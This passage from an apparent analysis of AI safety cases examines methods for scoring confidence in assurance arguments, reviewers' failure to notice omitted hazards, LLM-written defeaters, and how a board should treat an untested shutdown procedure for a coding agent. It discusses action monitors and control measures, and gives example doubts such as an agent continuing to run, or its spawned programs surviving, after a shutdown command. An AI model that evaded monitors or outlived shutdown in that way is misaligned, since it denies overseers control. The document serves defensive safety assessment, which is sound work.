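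Deleting D from the list raises all four results: the average to 0.984, the product to 0.734, the sum-of-doubts bound to 0.694 and the lower end of the range to 0.387. Barrett and colleagues point out that, with products or sums of doubts, adding any uncertain claim lowers overall confidence, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the figure by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

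### How much confidence each claim needs

Barrett and colleagues applied the product and sum-of-doubts rules to a small part of Goemans and colleagues' hacking template. The claim is that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This depends on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the developer takes the system offline within one more day. Four side-claims about the evidence and reasoning bring the total to seven components. With illustrative confidence values between 0.6 and 0.9, the product was 0.17. The doubts added up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts bound was 0.

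They then calculated how much confidence each component would need for 95% confidence in the overall claim, if all seven had the same value p:

- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927.
- Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929.

Under either rule, each component needs about 99.3%. A case with a hundred components would need about 99.95% for each.

Nobody could justify 99.3% confidence in a shutdown procedure that has never been run, so the requirement should keep D from passing. But it would also block many carefully examined claims, especially forecasts of how staff will behave in an emergency. Assessors who know that a lower figure will make the case fail may feel pressure to enter 99.3% for every component, tested or not. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies to claims that are independent and all necessary. Several different lines of evidence for the same claim could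 make the target easier to reach.

### The NASA counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability table for each variable. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages.

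Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, first tried to reproduce each paper's own example. They then changed some inputs to describe a situation where the right answer was fairly obvious, such as a system with strong evidence about every hazard except one. They kept the original weights and formulas wherever possible so that nobody could blame a strange result on misuse of the method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. For the other three, including the one by Guiochet and colleagues, they had no suitable worked example to modify.

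In six methods, good evidence hid evidence that was missing or unfavourable. One of these methods, by Ayoub and colleagues, divides the assessment of each piece of evidence into sufficient, insufficient and uncertain shares. When an argument covers several hazards, the method takes a weighted average of each share. Ayoub and colleagues used equal weights in their example, which Graydon and Holloway expanded from two hazards to twenty-one. For each of the first twenty, a mathematical proof is supposed to show that the design has eliminated the hazard, and Graydon and Holloway rated each proof 0.80 sufficient.

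They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the proof software for the twentieth hazard, so that the proof did not show what it was meant to. They rated this proof only 0.05 sufficient and 0.90 insufficient. The top claim still came out as 0.765 sufficient:

| Situation | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence on all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
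| One faulty proof, rated 0.90 insufficient | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same faulty proof, rated 0.90 uncertain | 0.765 | 0.098 | 0.137 |
| Sound proofs, but one hazard occurs far more often than allowed | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues did not define an exact test for accepting an argument, but they rejected one whose uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. None of these four arguments has that problem, so Graydon and Holloway conclude that all of them would pass.

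The second and third rows describe the same fault. A proof of the wrong thing leaves the claim unexamined, so "uncertain" is the better rating, and Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that it might have been more appropriate. The choice of rating does not change the top claim's sufficiency, so a reader who sees only that value cannot tell an unexamined hazard from one that the evidence shows to be uncontrolled.

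Graydon and Holloway also merged the first nineteen of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or the quality of the evidence. They report that the top claim's sufficiency dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, which would turn acceptance into rejection. The 0.079 appears to be an arithmetic error. The three remaining hazards have sufficiencies of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.815, which add up to 1.665. Dividing that by three gives 0.555, while dividing it by the original 21 gives 0.079. The corrected argument would be 0.555 sufficient, 0.370 insufficient and 0.075 uncertain, and would probably still pass the method's test. The result still depends on how people divide up the hazards, but much less than the published figure suggests.

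More elaborate formulas can also hide a weak claim. A method by Zeng and colleagues uses a modified version of Dempster's rule to divide belief among five levels of confidence. In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system has four safety requirements, with very high confidence in three and very low confidence in the fourth. The method assigns 97.3% of belief to "very high confidence" that the system is safe, compared with 98.8% when all four requirements have strong support.

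Multiplication produced the opposite problem in a method by Cyra and Górski. Graydon and Holloway described a system with twenty hazards. They were certain that the developers had controlled four of them, had "very high" confidence about thirteen and "high" confidence about three. The method gave the safety claim only "very low" confidence. The result was the same when they were certain about nineteen hazards and had almost no support for the twentieth. A threshold strict enough to reject the second system would also reject the first, even though the doubts about the first are only modest.

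### When the list of hazards is worthless

A side-claim can also have little effect on the combined confidence. Zhao and colleagues used a Bayesian network to assess the claim that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument works only if the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in its completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% and left everything else unchanged, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

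The cause was Zhao and colleagues' probability table, which they called "very arbitrary". Even for an incomplete hazard list, it gave at least an 80% chance that the premises were adequate, so a worthless list could never reduce confidence in safety by more than a fifth. An assessor could reasonably be unsure whether a system with an incomplete list is safe, since any missing hazards might be harmless, but the 80% figure would still need its own evidence.

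Nešić and colleagues trace results like this to a general feature of such networks, which is that the probability of a conclusion includes the chance that it is true even though some of its premises are false. People can rarely estimate that chance reliably. Their alternative leaves it out and calculates a lower limit on the conclusion's probability from the cases in which every premise is true. They also check that the argument is properly formed before calculating anything. The method gave the results they expected on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but the lower limit still depends on what people enter for each premise.

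Graydon and Holloway built their examples to make the methods fail, so the study does not show how often they would fail in practice. A method could still be accurate on average despite some odd results, but Graydon and Holloway argue that the people proposing it must show this with controlled experiments or historical studies. Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical assessment. One was an experiment with 31 students, and the other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. They do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong, but they conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to release a critical system until there is much better evidence that the methods work.

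### Different rules for different arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby originally recommended multiplying confidence up through the argument, and summing doubts as a cautious fallback. They abandoned both as general rules in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Confidence in the top claim always came out very low, and the argument's structure hardly affected it.

Their new method starts from the reason an author gave a claim several subclaims. Two subclaims may, for example, be separate checks of the same thing. In logic, both must be true for the argument to be sound, but a second check should make people more confident, whereas multiplication makes them less so. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as the share of possible concerns about a claim that its subclaims eliminate. The right calculation then depends on how the concerns covered by each subclaim overlap. They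 illustrate the rules with three subclaims that have confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent checks of the same claim | Multiply the doubts, then subtract from 1 | 0.997 |
| Contained: one subclaim covers everything the others cover | Use the highest confidence | 0.9 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the problem | Take an average, weighted by risk | 0.85 with equal weights |
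| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before it | Multiply the confidence in each, given that the earlier ones are true | 0.761 |

The cumulative result uses conditional confidence of 0.89 for the second subclaim and 0.95 for the third, because each is more likely if the earlier ones are true. The old product rule would give 0.612, and the sum of doubts would give 0.55. The choice of rule can therefore affect the result more than moderate differences in the evidence, and someone has to justify that choice.

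That justification goes in a side-claim, and the method multiplies the combined confidence by the confidence in the side-claim. Suppose testers are 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90% confidence in the same claim. Multiplying the doubts, 0.05 × 0.10, leaves a doubt of 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If an assessor is only 90% confident that the two checks are independent, the final confidence falls to just under 90%.

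Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim also removes the strange result about the list of hazards. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, confidence in safety is 89.9% when confidence in the list's completeness is 99.9%, and 0.09% when confidence in its completeness is 0.1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby still multiply confidence figures when each step in an argument depends on the earlier ones. This applies to Barrett and colleagues' claim about taking an AI system offline within seven days, because updating the safety case depends on detecting the attack, and shutting the system down depends on both. With confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in the three steps, the product is about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this calculation exact for the figures given, because each subclaim already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

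For the twenty safeguards, however, the new method can give the same result as averaging. Bloomfield and Rushby give hazards and system components as typical examples of partitions. An assessor who treated each safeguard as covering a separate, equal part of the risk would again get 0.960. Better weights would help, but someone would have to judge how much harm a failed shutdown could do. If the shutdown procedure covered 60% of the risk, for example, the result would be 0.694.

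Weights also affect Graydon and Holloway's objection about dividing hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because real arguments divide naturally and a smaller piece of a test campaign would provide less confidence than the whole. This reply is weaker when each smaller hazard has its own strong proof. A better safeguard is to make the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replaced, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

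### The check before the calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that most methods, including their own, are "not particularly sensitive" to low confidence in one subclaim among many, so they rely on an earlier stage to catch it. Before calculating confidence, assessors must settle every defeater and every part of the argument marked as unfinished, and judge that each parent claim follows logically from its subclaims. In the case with twenty-one hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby expect that an assessor would refuse to accept the claim with the faulty proof as true. Work on the case would then stop before anyone calculated the 0.765.

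Under this procedure, there is no total to report while the shutdown procedure has an open defeater. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about the earlier version of Assurance 2.0, in which any probability attached to a claim above an unresolved defeater is meaningless. This is a good answer to the counterexamples, but it also supports Graydon and Holloway's main point that a high score alone is not a safe reason to accept a system, because the protection comes from people recognising that a claim is still open.

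An untested claim might go unrecognised if it appears as an assumption. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the argument that a program is correct gives 99% confidence that its specification is correct, 97% that it passed its tests, and 92% that the test oracle used to judge the results is correct. The average is 96%, although no evidence supports the figure for the oracle.

In this example, the calculation helps Bloomfield and Rushby see that low confidence in the oracle is pulling down the average, so they add an assessment of whether the specification is testable and reviews of the oracle itself. Confidence in the oracle rises to 98%, and so does the average. They also build a Bayesian network of the example by hand to show how the parts depend on one another. In the first version, an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing its tests. Requiring high confidence that the specification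 is testable before testing begins reduces this to 13%. They stress that all these numbers are invented and that the value lies in exploring how the parts of the argument affect one another.

The oracle attracted attention only because its 92% was lower than the other figures. If someone had entered 99% for it, also without evidence, the average would have been 98.3%, higher than the average after the extra work. So Bloomfield and Rushby's suggestion to keep products and sums of doubts as supplementary warnings helps only when people enter figures honestly. A low result can prompt a search for the weak claim, but an untested claim given a high figure will not produce a low result.

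The score could even rise if assessors wrongly accepted the missing shutdown drill as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors either omit negligible residual doubts from the total or give each one a number, and omitting D would raise the average from 0.960 to 0.984.

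## Do reviewers notice what was never examined?

Readers must therefore catch untested claims themselves and also notice any claims missing from the diagram. Psychologists have studied how well people notice missing items, but in research about cars rather than AI safety.

### The car that would not start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. It used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

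One group of college students saw the full tree. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The instructions did not mention the removal but warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Everyone then estimated, for each branch, how many of every 100 delays from starting failures it caused.

Anyone who noticed the gaps should have added the missing branches' share to "other". Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. With the first three branches removed, "other" should have risen to the total of 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%.

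| Who took part, and what was missing | "Other" with the full tree | What it should have become | What it became | Share of the needed rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People gave most of the pruned branches' share to the branches that remained. The battery's share, for instance, grew from 26.4% to 43.2%. A second study had the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. If the same holds for safety cases, leaving out a hazard makes the whole system look safer.

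The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made 41% of the needed adjustment, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still made less than half of the needed adjustment.

A reviewer of the coding agent could make the same mistake if the diagram showed the filter, the screening and the monitor but left out the shutdown procedure. The reviewer might think those three were nearly the whole list. The reviewer would not even have the reminder the students had, because GSN has no standard box for "all other hazards". The closest equivalent is the side-claim that the list is complete.

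The comparison is limited in two ways. The students were estimating frequencies, and nobody had asked them to look for omissions, as a good reviewer would. The experiment also had no equivalent of the shutdown procedure in the running example, which appears on the diagram as an untested claim.

### Why people overlook what is missing

Slovic and colleagues blamed availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A branch labelled "ignition system" brings ignition faults to mind, but one labelled "all other problems" brings up very little.

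There are two other possible explanations. People might have put a removed cause under one of the remaining branches because the categories were ambiguous, or they might reasonably have trusted whoever drew the tree to include all the major causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations along with availability. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately watched people think up causes and sort them into categories. Availability was a broad problem and ambiguity sometimes added to it, but none of the effect came from credibility. This suggests that telling reviewers to distrust the author would not fix the problem.

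*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes another cause. People seem to start by giving every listed option an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. If so, "other" starts at one seventh in the full tree and one quarter in a pruned one, whichever branches are missing. Its share would rise a little if the missing branches were trivial, and far too little if they were the main causes. Across five studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

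Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated experiments from Fox and Rottenstreich's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) with 603 Americans. Dividing the options differently again changed the probabilities people gave in several scenarios, though the effect was weaker than in the original. Ding and Feldman did not repeat the fault-tree task, so their results support the car experiment only indirectly.

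In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), too, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. In the same study, people who had to come up with more reasons for a failure gave *less* weight to "other" than people who had to come up with fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. This happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject, so asking an inexperienced reviewer to name ten missing hazards may leave that reviewer too confident that few others remain.

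Strigini (1996) applied this kind of psychology to safety assessment in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*. He expected experts to be fairly reliable at finding errors in a design, because errors leave cues that experts have learned to recognise. Omissions are harder to find. An expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees for similar systems, so the expert needs to have seen enough of those trees and learned what each one lacked. Few people have reviewed many safety cases for AI agents, and fewer have found out afterwards what they missed.

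### What studies of assurance reviewers have measured

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases in industries such as carmaking, aviation and defence. One interviewer spoke to all 19, and two analysts then coded the responses.

| Way of gaining confidence | People who had used it |
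|---|---|
| Review by peers or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Checking each step of reasoning in turn | 5 |
| Numerical methods | 2 |

Review was the only method that every participant had used, and one thought people relied on it too much. Only five described a review in which someone checks at each step of the argument whether the subclaims support the conclusion. They contrasted this with reviews of spelling or notation, which would be unlikely to reveal that nobody had run a shutdown drill.

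Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of numerical methods. Some worried that a manager would trust an unreliable number simply because it was a number. Most of these critics had never used such a method on a real system, so their opinions are weak evidence about how well the methods work. But those opinions help explain why so few companies use the methods.

One participant's organisation had already written several safety cases for its product. When it searched for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of them hard to fix. This suggests that ordinary reviews had missed a good deal. It doesn't show that the problems were found because of defeaters, since any fresh look might have found some of them. People who used defeaters complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking.

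Diemert and colleagues recruited from their own professional networks, so their sample may include a higher proportion of enthusiasts than the industry does. They also recorded what people said about their methods, and someone who overlooks untested claims will not know to mention it.

Graydon and Holloway found two studies offered as evidence for numerical methods: Cyra and Górski's experiment with 31 students and Nair and colleagues' survey of 21 safety experts. Neither shows whether reviewers notice what was never examined. The survey recorded what experts thought of a method, and an expert can approve of a method that hides untested claims.

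None of these studies measured whether a notation helps reviewers catch untested claims. To find out, researchers would have to plant known gaps in a safety case, draw the case in several notations, give each version to different reviewers, and count both the gaps they found and their false alarms. For example, the shutdown procedure might have no evidence in one version, only a worthless screenshot as evidence in another, and be missing from the diagram in a third. GSN's hollow diamond could plausibly help reviewers notice a claim that has no evidence, but it cannot help them notice a safeguard that is missing from the diagram.

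Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that any of these notations exposes gaps to real reviewers is itself largely unexamined.

### Doubts written and graded by language models

Safety cases are hard to review partly because they are long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It notes that reviewers faced with so much material may check the presentation but not the argument. Language models do not get tired, so several groups have tried using them to review safety cases.

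Researchers first tried asking models to write doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) summarises this work from 2024. Gohar, who later led the work on Defeater Cards, and colleagues reported preliminary success. Shahandashti and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo could suggest doubts specific to a field, such as software bugs or environmental risks. Viger and colleagues generated 171 doubts about two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control (317 elements) and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN (506 elements).

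By November 2025, Yu and colleagues were asking models to review whole safety cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts based on those rules, and gave the prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with cases from healthcare, carmaking and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also made things up and wrote comments too general to be useful. A comment such as "This claim needs more evidence" could apply to any claim, so it doesn't help a reader tell an untested shutdown procedure from a well-tested filter.

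Much stronger models have since replaced all four, and a current one would probably write better reviews. The choice of measures is a more lasting problem, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative about everything it mentions and still miss a claim that nobody tested. Researchers can detect such omissions only with cases whose gaps they already know.

The July 2026 study by Rohlinger and colleagues is about judging doubts that a model has written. Two human reviewers had scored each of Viger and colleagues' doubts on three parts: what the flaw is, where in the case it lies, and why it matters. Each part got 0 if absent, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable. One doubt about the collider was that the case relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam loss. It scored 2 for "what" and "where" but 1 for "why", because the explanation merely assumed that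 the system might fail.

The two reviewers often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the 75 doubts about the cruise control (56%) when rating why each one mattered. Each reviewer gave a 2 about two-thirds of the time, so chance alone would produce 57% agreement. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was −0.024.

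| Part of the doubt | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

Kappa tends to be low when most scores are the same, so these figures make the reviewers look somewhat worse than the raw agreement does. Even so, a doubt's score on "why" depended heavily on who was reading it, and that is the part a company would use to decide which doubts to investigate.

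Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to score doubts automatically, using the doubts whose scores the reviewers had agreed on. Its average F1 was 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the classifier's labels are right with how many of the correct labels it finds. The correct labels here are human scores, so a classifier can apply the reviewers' standards more consistently than they do and still repeat their mistakes. Training on agreed cases also leaves out the doubts that people find difficult to score.

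Such a tool may also favour doubts about what the case already discusses. Two of its inputs are whether a doubt refers to a linked element of the case and how closely its wording resembles the text there. If the author left a shutdown procedure out of the case, a doubt about it has no such element to refer to, except perhaps the parent claim. The study also uses "completeness" to mean that a single doubt has all its parts, not that the list of doubts is complete. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's 2025 warning that generic searches for defeaters may not be a substitute for safety analysis, in which engineers work out how the system itself could cause harm.

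### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many doubts they have both missed, using the same method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably holds about half of all the fish.

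Suppose one reviewer of the coding agent finds 12 doubts, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the rest, those 10 doubts are about half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers listed 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different doubts, so about 4 remain unlisted.

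The calculation needs two lists of doubts, both written before the reviewers talk to each other. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case started this way, each reading it alone and noting their doubts. The calculation can't use scores for doubts that someone else wrote, like those in Rohlinger and colleagues' study, because neither rater was searching for doubts.

With such small numbers, the answer is very sensitive to the overlap:

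| Doubts on both lists | Different doubts listed | Estimated total | Estimated number unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

Someone also has to decide which of the two reviewers' doubts match. One reviewer may write "the agent may keep running after a shutdown command" and the other may write "programs the agent started may survive it". The estimate depends on whether these count as one doubt or two.

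Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they push the estimate down. Suppose there are really 30 doubts. The first reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of 20 of them, and the second has a 50% chance. The other 10 would occur only to someone who had operated a live agent, which neither reviewer has done. On average, the first reviewer finds 12 doubts, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The 10 doubts that neither could find don't affect any of these three numbers, so the estimate is still 20, but 14 doubts are unlisted instead of 4.

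The estimate can be too low even if every doubt can be found. Suppose there are 10 obvious doubts and 10 subtle ones, and each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding each obvious doubt and a 20% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds 11 doubts, 8.5 of which the other also finds, so together they list 13.5. The formula gives an estimated total of 14.2, which implies that less than one doubt is unlisted, but 6.5 are. The estimate is too low because the reviewers overlap mostly on the obvious doubts, and under the formula a large overlap means that few doubts remain.

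In general, if N is the true number of doubts, and p and q are the average chances that the first and second reviewers find one:

expected overlap = N × (pq + covariance)

The covariance is positive when doubts that are easy for one reviewer to find tend to be easy for the other. This makes the estimate too small, because it increases the overlap, which is the denominator. The covariance can also be negative, for example if one reviewer looks only for security problems and the other only for operators' mistakes. They will then share few doubts, and the estimate will be too high. A positive covariance is much more likely for two people with similar training who read the same document, so the company should treat 4 as a minimum.

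Two copies of one language model would be a particularly poor pair because they would probably produce similar lists, which would bring the formula's estimate of missing items close to zero. A model paired with an engineer who has run live systems should give a better estimate, though both would still be reading the developer's description of the agent.

The company can test for a shared blind spot by removing the shutdown procedure from the copy of the case that both reviewers receive. If neither asks how operators stop the agent, both have missed the same gap, and the company has reason to distrust a low estimate.

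## What should a decision-maker do about an unexamined claim?

A decision-maker who finds an untested claim still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the coding agent's company has built the missing screening, repaired the action monitor and tested both thoroughly. Only the shutdown procedure (D) is left, and nobody has ever run it. The board can put off judging D, but keeping the agent off the market in the meantime is also a decision, and it has its own drawbacks.

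### Who has to supply the evidence?

The board can treat the claim that D works as false until someone proves it, treat it as true until someone disproves it, or withhold judgement and record that nobody knows.

| Default | Who has to supply evidence | Effect on D | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as false | The developer | Blocks the release and puts D with the broken safeguards | Replacing something that works |
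| Treat as true | Anyone who objects | Counts D towards acceptance | Releasing an agent that nobody can stop |
| Withhold judgement | Whoever wants to act on the claim | Blocks the release and puts D on the list for testing | Leaving the question open for years |

Treating the claim as false follows from the usual presumption that a system is unsafe. The developer should carry the burden of proof because it has the agent, the engineers and the logs. An outside critic who suspects that D fails cannot run a drill. If critics had to prove the fault, weak claims would stand because nobody outside could test them.

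A decision-maker can still reasonably treat an untested claim as true if a mistake would do little harm or would soon be noticed. Every safety case depends on background claims that nobody tests, such as the claim that the clocks used for the test logs are roughly right. Assuming that a shutdown procedure works is harder to justify, because a fault might be noticed only in an emergency.

Barrett and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on confidence, withhold judgement: an unsettled doubt stops the release without declaring D broken.

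But withholding judgement leaves the current situation in place. Before release, it keeps the agent off the market. But suppose the agent has been in use for six months when an engineer discovers that the only drill was run on an older version. If the board now withholds judgement, the agent keeps running, just as it would if the board had assumed that D works. The company therefore needs a rule for systems already in use, such as suspending the agent unless a new drill succeeds within a week.

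### The case against treating everything unknown as unsafe

Besides the risk of rebuilding something that only needed a test, there are broader objections to this default.

A determined reviewer can always name another circumstance that the tests left out. If each one blocks the release, no system will ever pass, including systems that would replace something worse. For example, customers who cannot get a new agent might keep using an old one that has no monitor.

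Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole industry. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, but every developer can use it to justify going ahead by pointing to the others. As a partial check, if a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the policy requires the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report, in addition to the executives who normally do.

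Treating an unexamined claim as false is not always cautious. For example, an alarm might sound while an agent is halfway through changing a customer's database, when nobody has tested whether stopping the agent suddenly would leave the data intact. An operator who assumes a sudden stop would damage the data may hesitate to stop an agent that is doing harm.

A blanket rule can also discourage honesty. If each untested claim on the list counts as a failure, a team can improve its results by listing fewer claims.

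The board can accept all these objections and still refuse to count D as working. It then has to compare the downsides of releasing the agent with the downsides of waiting.

### Judging by the worst case

Suppose a breach causes a loss of 100 and holding the agent back causes a loss of 20, in whatever units the company uses. For simplicity, consider each safeguard alone, as it was before any repairs, and assume the released agent will attempt one harmful action that only this safeguard can stop. If the safeguard stops the action with probability p, the expected loss from release is 100 × (1 − p). Holding the agent back therefore has the lower expected loss when p is below 0.8.

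A range of probabilities gives a range of costs. The cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected cost is lowest:

| Safeguard | Probability of success | Expected cost of release | Choice by the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refusal filter | 0.968 to 1 | 0 to 3.2 | Release |
| B. Plug-in screening, known to be missing | 0 | 100 | Hold back |
| C. Action monitor, results pooled | 0.490 to 0.510 | 49 to 51 | Hold back |
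| D. Shutdown procedure | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 | Hold back |

The rule keeps D from counting towards acceptance, but it gives the same answer for B, C and D. Walley preferred one option to another only if the first was better at every probability in the range. Holding back meets that test for B and C. For D, neither option does, so Walley's rule leaves the choice open and shows that more information could change the decision.

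Worst-case choice can also lead to large losses. The board would hold the agent back even if doing so meant losing 99, to avoid a loss of 100 that it has no particular reason to expect. Under a milder rule, minimax regret, the board compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If it holds back and D would have worked, it has lost 20. If it releases the agent and D fails, it has lost 80 more than it needed to. The board should still hold back under this rule, but it would release the agent if holding back meant losing more than 50.

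If the board also judged testing strictly by the worst case, it would never pay for a drill. In the worst case D never works, so every drill fails, and the company pays for the drills as well as the 20 for holding back. The board would then keep the agent off the market indefinitely without learning whether D works. The board can avoid this by using the worst case to decide about release and a different method to decide about testing.

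### What is a test worth?

Information is useful to the board only if it could change the decision. Suppose D's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, so release has an expected loss of 50. Holding back has a loss of only 20, so the board holds back.

Now suppose the board could learn the exact rate before deciding. It would release the agent only if the rate turned out to be above 0.8. The value of knowing is the average saving:

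∫ [20 − 100(1 − p)] dp, from p = 0.8 to p = 1, which equals 2

The rate has a one in five chance of being high enough, and in those cases the board saves 10 on average. The company should therefore pay up to 2 for perfect knowledge of D.

For C, with its hundred results pooled, the average is also 0.5, and the board again holds back. But the pooled results put the rate close to 0.5, and the chance that it is above 0.8 is less than one in a hundred billion, so knowing the rate exactly would be worth a few trillionths. The company should test D, but running the monitor through more of the same tests would waste money.

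The company should still investigate C, because pooling the results of the monitor's two campaigns hides the difference between them. Suppose the agent's real working conditions are equally likely to resemble either campaign. If the company learned that they resemble the good one, the expected cost of release would be about 11.5, a saving of 8.5. The chance of this is one in two, so knowing which campaign applies is worth about 4.2, more than twice as much as perfect knowledge of D.

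Real drills give imperfect knowledge. After one successful drill, D's probability of working next time rises to two thirds, and release would still cost 33. A single drill is therefore worth nothing unless the company is willing to run more. Four successes in a row would lower the cost of release to 16.7, so a plan to run four drills is worth 0.67, and a plan to run ten is worth 1.36. A board that based its decision on the worst case would need nine successes in a row, because only then does the lower end of D's range exceed 0.8.

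These values depend on the kind of uncertainty the board has. A shutdown procedure may be simple software that either always works or never works. If those two possibilities are equally likely, the average is still 0.5, but one drill would settle the matter and be worth 10. An optimistic board still has a reason to test. With a prior equivalent to nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure, the board would release the agent without a drill, at an expected loss of 10. Perfect knowledge would still be worth about 1.07, because it could reveal that D is much worse than the board thinks.

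### Which doubts come first?

A company cannot calculate the value of a test for every doubt in a large safety case. Barrett and colleagues suggest a quicker way to put them in order. The team starts with doubts about the reasoning, since a faulty step could make the argument invalid. Next come doubts that would force the biggest changes to the system or the argument if they proved justified, because such changes can make earlier tests worthless. The team ranks the rest by a score:

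score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt will prove justified. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the doubt were refuted. Effort is the work needed to settle the doubt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team chooses the three weights.

They try it on two doubts about the claim that a developer can detect a new AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. All the numbers are illustrative, and the weights are 1:

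| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers under pressure have not followed shutdown procedures | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

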